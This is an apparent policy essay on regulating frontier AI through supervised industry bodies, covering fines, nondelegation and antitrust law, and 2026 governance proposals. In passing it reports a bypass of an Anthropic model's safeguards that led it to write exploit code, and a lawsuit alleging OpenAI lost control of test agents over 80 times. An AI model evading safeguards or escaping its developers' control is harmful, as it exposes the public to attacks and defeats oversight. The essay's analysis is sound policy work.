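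FINRA and the NASD had regularly examined the brokerage. FINRA pointed out that it had no authority over the advisory business, which was the SEC's responsibility. This defense was partly fair, but a committee of FINRA's own board concluded in 2009 that its examiners had come across facts they should have followed up.

The SEC had less excuse for missing Madoff's fraud. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations. One complainant, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos, argued in a long, detailed memo in 2005 that the reported returns were impossible. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators an account number at the clearing house that should have held his clients' shares. A call to the clearing house would have shown that the shares were not there. Madoff expected to be caught within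 days, but the investigators did not follow up.

So an agency with subpoena power, jurisdiction and a detailed tip did no better than the industry body. The SEC staff were mostly inexperienced, and they accepted Madoff's explanations for contradictions they had noticed. They failed to check his claims with someone independent of him. An AI regulator with full legal powers could fail in the same way if it relied on developers' descriptions of their own systems.

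### Penalties on the grid

NERC's regional bodies find violations through audits, investigations and self-reports from utilities. The utility can contest a finding or settle. NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019) covers ten violations of its security standards by an unnamed company, which discovered all ten while preparing for an audit and reported them itself. This suggests that the prospect of an inspection can lead companies to find problems before the inspectors arrive.

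After a settlement, a committee of NERC's board approves the penalty and NERC files it with FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it or the utility asks for a review. FERC lets most penalties stand, which is consistent with the deference that worries Hammond. FERC also looks at cases in which NERC chose not to impose a penalty. NERC has a streamlined track for minor violations that a utility has fixed. In one annual review, FERC and NERC staff jointly checked 32 of 173 such cases, according to McMillan's *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights*.

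The law allows fines of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. Certrec's *Cooperative Energy Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6; Received $20,000 Penalty* describes a 2025 case in which a utility had used the wrong factor for one piece of equipment and so overestimated a power line's capacity by 22 percent. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* mentions a $175,000 settlement with Georgia Power, a much larger company.

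NERC's best-known large penalty is a $10 million settlement in 2019 over 127 violations of its physical and cyber security standards. NERC withheld the utility's name, but SecurityWeek reported that news organizations had identified it as Duke Energy. The previous record for security violations was $2.7 million, according to the law firm Steptoe. Many of the 127 violations had lasted a long time, but even if each had lasted a single day, the penalty could reach $201 million at today's maximum. FERC and NERC had earlier reached a joint $25 million settlement with Florida Power & Light over a 2008 blackout in Florida.

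Keeping a utility's name secret weakens a penalty further, because the utility's reputation suffers little. FERC and NERC ordinarily keep names confidential to encourage self-reporting and avoid revealing weaknesses to attackers, as Willkie's *Major utilities sanctioned for cybersecurity violations* (2019) explains. AI developers would make the same two arguments, and both have some merit.

Modest penalties may be enough for much of what NERC regulates. A utility that skips an equipment check saves a little money but makes the grid it depends on less reliable. It must also fix the violation, which often costs more than the settlement. A frontier developer can gain much more by breaking a rule.

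### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a rule requires a developer to finish its safety tests before releasing a model, and finishing them would delay the release by 30 days. The developer earns $50 billion a year, and a tenth of its revenue during the delay depends on having the new model out. Skipping the tests gains it

$50 billion × 30/365 × 0.1 ≈ $411 million.

A fine deters the violation only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the developer's $411 million gain. If the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must be more than about $822 million.

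| Penalty | Amount | Share of the $822 million needed |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's largest fine | $57 million | 7% |
| All of FINRA's fines and surrendered profits in 2023 | $103.2 million | 13% |
| NERC's 2019 security penalty | $10 million | 1% |
| NERC's legal maximum for one violation lasting 30 days | $47.5 million | 6% |
| California's SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | 0.1% |
| EU AI Act, maximum of 3 percent of worldwide revenue | $1.5 billion | 182% |

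A $57 million fine would outweigh the gain from avoiding a delay of about two days. Better detection could not make up for so small a fine, because even a developer certain to be caught would profit from this violation unless the fine exceeded $411 million. The EU's maximum fine is large enough because it rises with the company's revenue. It would deter the violation if the chance of detection was above about 27 percent and the developer expected the Commission to impose the full amount.

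The example counts revenue instead of profit, and running a model for customers is expensive. It also counts sales that would only be delayed, since some customers would buy a month later. Both points make the real gain smaller, but a developer that loses a month may also lose customers to a competitor for years, which makes the gain larger. The calculation assumes that the company weighs fines only by their average cost, and it ignores lawsuits, damage to reputation, and managers who would obey the rule anyway. The $822 million is therefore only a rough indication of scale. If a twentieth of revenue were at stake, the fine would still have to exceed $411 million.

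Suspending the model would avoid much of this problem. The cost of a suspension grows with the product's earnings, so officials would not have to estimate the company's profits. In the same example, a developer with a one-half chance of being caught would gain nothing by skipping the tests if the penalty were a 60-day suspension.

Thomas would have the industry body examine developers and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. Under his proposal, the government supervisor would handle major violations that called for a suspension or a substantial fine, and it could also act on its own if the industry body did nothing. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI policy, wants government to review every serious sanction before it takes effect. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), he points to a federal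 appeals court that objected in 2024 to FINRA expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

### Developers outside the body

Like AI developers today, brokers could once operate outside any industry body. Hoefer notes that Congress did not generally require them to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. But leaving the NASD was expensive even before then, because the 1938 law let the NASD forbid its members to give outside firms the discounts that dealers gave each other. A firm without membership therefore had trouble making money from new stock issues.

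Expulsion from an AI body would hurt a developer only if cloud companies or large customers also turned it away. No law lets AI companies jointly shut out a competitor, whereas the 1938 law explicitly let the NASD treat outsiders worse. The federal government could apply pressure more safely by buying only from developers that meet the body's standards, as Thomas suggests. That would matter most to companies that want government contracts.

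Some companies would never join an industry body. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American industry body has no authority over Moonshot, and a rule that binds only American developers could lead customers to switch to models that nobody has tested under that rule.

Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the industry body's rules without a vote on them, the same terms on which foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges. American officials cannot easily punish a company in Beijing, so the law would restrict businesses they can reach. Cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on AI could not offer a foreign model until the industry body had certified the version used in the United States.

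Open-weight models are harder to control. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, but no order can recall files that thousands of people have copied. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Thomas would have the supervisor keep a register of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. American businesses could deploy only those models and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards.

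These measures would cover much of the commercial market. Thomas concedes that they would reach businesses better than individuals, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That is more reassuring about accidents in ordinary products than about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can run a downloaded model privately and has no reason to use a registered host. Kahn points out that the rules also could not stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for its own use. Only an agreement between states could check that.

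### The federal restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Export controls imposed on June 12 required Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 remained unavailable until July 1.

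According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several weaker Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order removed one source of an ability that was still available elsewhere, including from a foreign developer the order did not cover.

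The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. But according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic had not received detailed written support for the government's position when it shut the models down.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the basis was most likely a 2018 export law under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a license. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. It was also unclear why officials had singled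 out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some observers suspected that they were targeting the company.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and sent officials the names of proposed customers for feedback. It called the arrangement voluntary but said it did not want this to become the normal process.

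CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the executive order of June 2, which rules out mandatory licensing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not say what the company had changed during the talks.

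Critics called this licensing under another name. They complained that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials decide which companies may reach the market (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, described it as an informal regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A company can't easily refuse a request from a government that has just forced a competitor's models offline.

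Part of the missing standard is technical, and developers can help write it. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of defeating a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A shared score would have given officials and Anthropic a common way to describe the Amazon report. Someone would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model away from millions of users, and only the government could impose that decision on a developer that disagreed.

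### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone to court, a slower and more open form of enforcement. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the intrusion into Hugging Face. The suit relies on general state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, activities that endanger or interfere with a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices in question, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

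The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knew of only a few such incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

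A state investigation produced the figure of 80 incidents, but the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Alabama's attorney general had issued a separate subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A company with good lawyers can resist a subpoena for months. Unlike an industry body relying on a membership contract, though, the state can ask a judge to compel an answer, and OpenAI can't end the matter by resigning.

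A court order to change how OpenAI isolates and monitors its test systems may matter more than civil penalties, because it could affect every later model. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would be large only if a court counted a very large number of violations.

To write such an order, a judge would have to decide what adequate isolation means, because the general laws behind the suit do not define it. A written industry standard could help the state by showing what other developers considered careful. It would not bind the judge, because American courts have held since a 1930s case about two tugboats that lacked working radios and lost their barges in a storm that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

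## Legal authority and public legitimacy

California's attorney general can sue OpenAI because state law gives him that power, and voters can replace him if they dislike how he uses it. An industry body needs some other basis for telling developers what to do. Even if the law allows the body to hold a given power, there may be no one who can hold it to account for using that power, and the people affected may not accept its decisions.

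FINRA's power is lawful, but the people it harms have fewer remedies than they would have against either an ordinary company or the state. Courts have long let it discipline brokers, but they usually don't treat it as part of the government, so brokers can't invoke most constitutional rights against it. Yet when someone sues a self-regulatory organization (SRO) like FINRA for damages, courts often give it the immunity of a government agency, as Hammond points out.

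### When a private body may use public power

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help exercise these powers only if a government agency stays in control. SAFA as planned would get all its powers from its members by contract, so the doctrine would not affect it. The doctrine would apply if Congress made membership compulsory or gave SAFA's rules the force of law.

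The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), which concerned a 1935 law that let companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with miners' representatives. The rest of the industry then had to keep to those hours. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some companies regulate competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. In 1937, Congress passed a new law that let coal producers propose prices but gave a federal commission the power to approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

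The Court returned to the subject in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to help calculate what telephone companies must pay into a fund for poor and rural customers. The Court approved the arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its figures before they take effect, and makes all the policy. The private company was "just doing arithmetic", whereas a body that decided how dangerous an AI model is allowed to be would be doing much more.

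### The horseracing cases

The best guide to what courts would allow for AI is a long dispute over the regulation of horseracing. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it.

At first the FTC could check only whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down for this reason in November 2022. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, much like the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law agree that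 its rulemaking is now constitutional, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The agreement implies that a law copying NERC for AI would carry more legal risk than one copying FINRA, because FERC can reject a NERC standard on policy grounds (which the FTC originally could not do with racing rules) but cannot rewrite it. Copying NERC would also repeat the delays of the winter standards.

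The courts have disagreed about whether the Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Authority can investigate, demand records, search stables, impose fines and go to court. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld these powers in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit did so in 2024, but the Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that they were unconstitutional. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings without deciding which court was right, and told the courts to reconsider them in light of the FCC case.

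In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in *Oklahoma v. United States*. Anyone the Authority punishes can ask an administrative law judge and then the FTC to review the case afresh, and either can suspend the penalty in the meantime. The FTC can also write rules to restrain overzealous investigators. The challengers had attacked the law as a whole, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The Sixth Circuit gave a simple counterexample in which a jockey is filmed whipping a horse too much and the only dispute is over the size of the penalty.

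The Fifth Circuit again reached the opposite result in June 2026. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that FTC review at the end of a case comes too late, because by then the Authority has investigated, searched and fined. Penalties don't automatically pause during an appeal, and many people settle before the FTC sees the case. The FTC has no say in whether the Authority sues. One veterinarian mistakenly left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. Private investigators found them two weeks after the ban began, and the veterinarian was fined $5,000 and lost the right to practice for 14 months. A judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

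The Sixth and Fifth Circuits disagree about what it means for an agency to be in control. The Sixth Circuit requires only that the agency can reverse the result, while the Fifth Circuit also requires that it can decide whether a case begins. The Fifth Circuit's test better reflects how enforcement affects a company, since an investigation is costly even when it ends without a penalty. But it would also require the agency to make many of the daily decisions that delegation is supposed to relieve it of.

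Duncan distinguished FINRA from the Authority but did not declare FINRA constitutional. The SEC can investigate brokers and enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause, and take away FINRA's role. The FTC has no equivalent powers over the Authority.

In May 2026, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The other side had until August 28 to respond, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Authority said it would seek review of its loss in the Fifth Circuit, and that court put its ruling on hold. As of July, the law remained in force in most of the country.

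Some critics would go further than either court. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because people who enforce federal law must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause prescribes, such as through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, applies the same requirement to the directors of any private body to which Congress gives government power. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument for the racing Authority, holding that under Supreme Court precedent the clause does not cover a corporation that the government did not create and whose directors it does not appoint.

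If public officials choose an AI body's board, as some reformers want, courts may put the board under the president's control. The SEC appoints the members of the accounting oversight board, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated them as government officers and made them easier to dismiss. The more say the government has in choosing a board, the more likely courts are to rule this way.

### Expulsion before review

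The D.C. Circuit considered expulsion, FINRA's harshest penalty, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, had raised an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop various practices while it appealed. The next year FINRA accused Alpine of violating the order to stop those practices more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately.

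Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but under FINRA's rules the expulsion would have taken effect first. A brokerage that can't deal with the public may well go out of business before the SEC decides. The court therefore held that Alpine was likely to win its claim that FINRA was using government power without government control. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or Alpine's deadline to appeal had passed.

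The ruling was narrow and preliminary, made before a full trial of the claims. The court let FINRA's hearing go ahead, did not decide whether FINRA's structure was constitutional, and did not object to ordinary fines.

### Which AI powers would need approval first

No court has ruled on an industry body for AI, so its powers have to be inferred from rulings on the bodies that regulate horse racing, coal and brokers. The table assumes that Congress has made membership compulsory, and gives the design most likely to survive a legal challenge in any of the courts that made those rulings.

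| Power of the industry body | What the government would have to do |
|---|---|
| Write tests and technical rules | Approve them before they bind anyone, and be able to rewrite them |
| Set the acceptable-risk level or decide which developers the rules cover | The same, treating the body's text as a recommendation |
| Examine records that members have to keep | Supervise, with the power to redirect or stop an examination |
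| Issue subpoenas or search premises | Approve each one in advance |
| Impose fines | Approve them, or at least review them in full before anyone has to pay |
| Expel a developer or block a model | Approve the decision before it takes effect |
| Sue | Decide whether to sue, and bring the case itself |

The Sixth Circuit would allow more than this, especially on subpoenas and fines. The entry on blocking a model extends *Alpine* a little, because a company can survive a delayed launch more easily than an expulsion. But a reviewer can't restore the months a developer has lost to its competitors, so the reasoning probably still applies.

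Requiring prior approval can delay action in an emergency. If a released model is helping people attack hospitals, nobody should have to wait through an appeal before stopping it. The simplest answer is to give the emergency power to the agency, which can act first and defend its order in court afterwards. The agency would then need staff who can judge an industry body's evidence within hours. Without them, it would be giving the approval the law requires to a private decision it had not properly assessed.

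### When competitors agree on safety

SAFA would avoid the nondelegation doctrine by staying voluntary, but a voluntary body of competitors is fully subject to antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulation published by George Washington University's law school, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on private governance of AI. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that proves such an agreement cost it money can collect three times its loss.

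*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) arose after the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teleprinter lines to two Texas securities dealers who were not members, without giving the dealers reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, even though federal law required it to regulate its members. The SEC had no power to review that kind of decision, so only antitrust law protected the dealers. An AI body that persuaded cloud companies to drop an uncooperative developer would be in a weaker position than the exchange, since no statute requires it to regulate anyone.

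Hydrolevel made a safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of a competing company sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the boiler code, and helped arrange an official letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. SAFA would face the same risk whenever an engineer on loan from one developer interpreted a standard that a competitor had to meet.

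In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic conduit for electrical wires wanted its product included in a private electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The producers argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in restraining competition.

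These cases allow a good deal of joint safety work. Competitors can usually develop common tests if the process is open, the reasons are technical, and outsiders can appeal. An agreement to delay models is much riskier legally, because it limits what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not accept the argument that competition itself was the danger. The ruling makes a joint pause harder for AI developers to defend, because their best reason for one is that competition pushes each of them to release models too early.

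Congress could remove the antitrust problem by exempting specific activities, such as sharing information about vulnerabilities or holding back models that fail a common test. A good exemption would require an agency's approval and protect developers outside the body. A 2004 law already protects standards organizations from triple damages if they notify the government of their work, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

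The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950, without new legislation, to bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and an agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let competing suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of masks and other medical goods.

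Such an agreement could cover a joint pause in response to a cyber or biological threat, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent regulator. Companies can decline to join, the purpose must be national defense, and the president's officials decide whether it goes ahead.

### Who should choose the level of risk

A law could satisfy all these courts and still leave too much to the industry. One argument against letting developers set the acceptable level of risk is that the risk also falls on people who did not choose it. An investor chooses a broker and can leave, but someone who dies in an epidemic that began with a misused AI model may never have used AI and would have had no vote in an industry body.

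Technical knowledge can't settle how much of that danger is fair, and some in the industry agree. In the podcast interview *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Google's president of global affairs says that how much perfection to demand of AI models, "99.9, 99.99", is a matter of democratic values. If a model received a billion dangerous requests, a 99.9% standard would allow 900,000 more failures than a 99.99% standard.

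People who expose others to serious danger without their consent should be accountable to them. Drivers and factory owners also endanger strangers, but they are bound by speed limits and pollution laws made by officials whom those strangers can vote out. An industry body answers to the developers that fund it, so it can advise on how much risk is acceptable but should not make the final decision.

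Democracies often leave important decisions to unelected experts. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates, which can put people out of work, but Congress wrote its goals into law and the Senate confirms its governors. An AI body could have similar freedom over methods if legislators first decided what it should achieve.

A better objection is that Congress has set no limit for AI, so each developer now chooses its own. If SAFA's members agreed on a stricter limit than they use today, everyone else would be safer, and the members would not need the public's permission to be more careful. This seems right, and it narrows the argument. The public has most reason to object when a private limit takes something away from it, for example by protecting developers who meet it from lawsuits or by overriding stricter state laws. The limit would then cap the protection people could demand, and they would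 have had no part in setting it.

### Public members on private boards

Supporters of industry bodies often reply that a board with a majority of public members can represent people outside the industry. The racing Authority and FINRA both have such boards. Five of the Authority's nine directors come from outside the industry, and a committee of seven independent people chose the first directors and recommends new ones.

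A director can be independent of the industry without being answerable to the public. Only the racing Authority's board can remove a director, by a two-thirds vote. FINRA's board appoints its own public governors. Council on Foreign Relations specialists warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities.

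Boards without a public majority can do much worse. North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, a hygienist and one consumer. When other businesses began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop. Most of the complaints that prompted the letters were about low prices, and few were about harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was subject to antitrust law, because practicing dentists controlled it and no state official actively supervised it.

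OpenAI's history shows that directors can have full legal authority and still be unable to uphold a decision. In November 2023, four of the six members of its nonprofit board, three of them from outside the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. The board needed the support of the company's employees and investors. Public directors of an AI body would be similarly weak if three developers supplied its money, experts and the models it tested.

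These two cases suggest that a public majority would need compulsory funding, its own technical staff, and someone outside the body who can remove a director for neglecting the public. Neither board had a public majority, so the cases can't show how often such majorities fail.

A public majority may not satisfy the industry either. Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby racetrack, sued over the formula used to calculate its roughly $2 million in fees to the racing Authority, and in April 2026 a federal court found the formula arbitrary. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September the company asked the FTC to review the Authority's governance and transparency. Churchill Downs has a financial reason to complain, but the court's ruling suggests that its complaint had some basis.

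### A supervisor the president can fire

If private directors can't supply public accountability, the obvious alternative is a government supervisor, but federal agencies have become less independent of the president. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court decided her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) says that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

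Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that a new AI agency, or a FINRA for AI under a federal official, would end up serving the president. This concern is reasonable because the White House has already used export controls against one developer without publishing its reasons, and has had CAISI's staff report to it informally. A president could use a supervisor's power over standards to favor a friendly company or punish a critical one.

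Gadinis would instead copy the way international accounting standards are set. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. A new board replaced it in 2001. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and drew their salaries from a foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over appointments but no control over the standards. For AI, a similar board would write requirements, and auditors would check that developers met them.

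The design handles industry influence well but political pressure less well. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the American accounting board, which has a similar structure, to relax its rules on how banks valued assets they could not easily sell. The board did so three weeks later. Independent experts may be harder for a president to dismiss, but legislators can still pressure a board because they can take away its role.

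The accounting model also depends on state enforcement. American companies follow accounting standards because the SEC requires them to and can punish those that don't. If Congress gave an independent AI board the power to fine developers or block models, the nondelegation cases would require an agency to control it, and after *Slaughter* the president would control the agency. Under current law, a board therefore probably couldn't have both much independence and much coercive power.

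Congress could reduce the president's influence by writing the acceptable level of risk into a statute, but that would not solve the problem. A president can dismiss the official who applies a statutory limit but cannot change the limit, and a developer can challenge an order that goes beyond it. A statute would protect less well against a president who wanted no AI regulation, because courts rarely force an agency to enforce a law. Such a president could tell the supervisor to do nothing. State attorneys general could still sue under their states' laws, unless Congress had overridden those laws.

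### Trust at home and abroad

Polls suggest Americans would distrust both an industry body and a government one. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 percent chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies.

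The surveys are more than a year old, and people who want independent experts may not have considered who would pay them or what would happen if a developer ignored them. None of the questions described a supervised SRO. The results still count against a body that developers control, and they offer little support for having officials do all the testing themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists add that the public would not trust a body that examined only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

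American approval would also do little for people elsewhere, who face many of the same risks but can't vote for Congress. Walker hopes an American body's standards could spread through agreements in which countries recognize each other's tests. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry, and would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. Foreign officials have reasons for caution, since the European Union imposes its own legal duties on AI developers and a US order in June 2026 cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models.

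Aviation regulators accept each other's work much less readily than they once did. For decades, regulators outside the United States relied heavily on the FAA's approval of Boeing's planes. But after the second 737 MAX crash, China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the plane before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, while European regulators did their own review, added conditions, and didn't clear it until January 2021.

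More than 140 jurisdictions now require international accounting standards set by a private board in London. They accepted the board's rules partly because regulators from several countries had a say in who ran it. The United States had pressed for the board's independence but never adopted its standards for American companies.

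## How the 2026 proposals divide the tasks

The 2026 proposals for frontier AI draw the line between private work and public power in several different places.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight in June, three months before reporters learned of SAFA. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main evaluator. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for mandatory outside evaluations and a government agency able to act on them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to how the FAA treats airplanes. All three plans include a public supervisor or evaluator, which SAFA lacks.

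In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* described a standards body much like Google's that would begin with voluntary reviews. Thomas published the most detailed design for a supervised SRO, and specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations proposed splitting the work among institutions with different funders. Only news reports describe the Treasury plan for a regulator under the SEC. The draft order for a public-private regulator later stalled. The U.S. House of Representatives also has a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

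In the table, a dash means that the proposal names nobody for the task.

| | Writes standards | Tests models | Approves auditors | Receives incident reports | Fines | Blocks a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | FARO, under an agency's veto | Developers, who attest to FARO | FARO oversees the audits | — | — | — |
| Hassabis | Standards body | Standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | — | — | — | A failed test, once review is compulsory |
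| OpenAI | CAISI | CAISI and certified assessors | CAISI | — | — | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Developers, within an agency's rules | Developers, then outside evaluators | Government, possibly by license | Agency | Agency | Agency, directly or through a court |
| Thomas | SRO; the supervisor approves and can rewrite | SRO | — | — | Supervisor, if substantial | A failed SRO test; the supervisor after release |
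| Council on Foreign Relations | A group without industry money | Public-interest institutions | — | — | — | — |
| Treasury plan | Regulator under the SEC | Regulator, by methods not yet public | — | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department sets minimum rules | Developers, then licensed verifiers | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Courts, at the request of attorneys general | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

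Only Anthropic and the bill's sponsors specify who would receive incident reports, and five of the eight proposals don't specify who would impose fines. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the plans for an industry body.

### Industry bodies under an agency

Google's proposed FARO would write technical standards that an agency could veto, and this arrangement has good precedents. Engineers wrote the boiler code that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces, and utilities wrote NERC's standards, though slowly. The American Medical Association, one of Google's own examples, doesn't fit because it can't stop a doctor from practicing. State medical boards issue the licenses.

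The record gives less support to Google's audits. At first, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own published framework. They would work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as developers' published summaries of their models. A developer could correct faults before the report became final and went to FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary.

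Google reasonably wants to protect secrets and encourage repairs. But under its proposal, developers would hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. An auditor with only standard documents would also have had little chance of discovering Boeing's changes to MCAS. Google's proposal also wouldn't require the final report to record faults that the developer has since fixed, so FARO might never learn how common such faults are.

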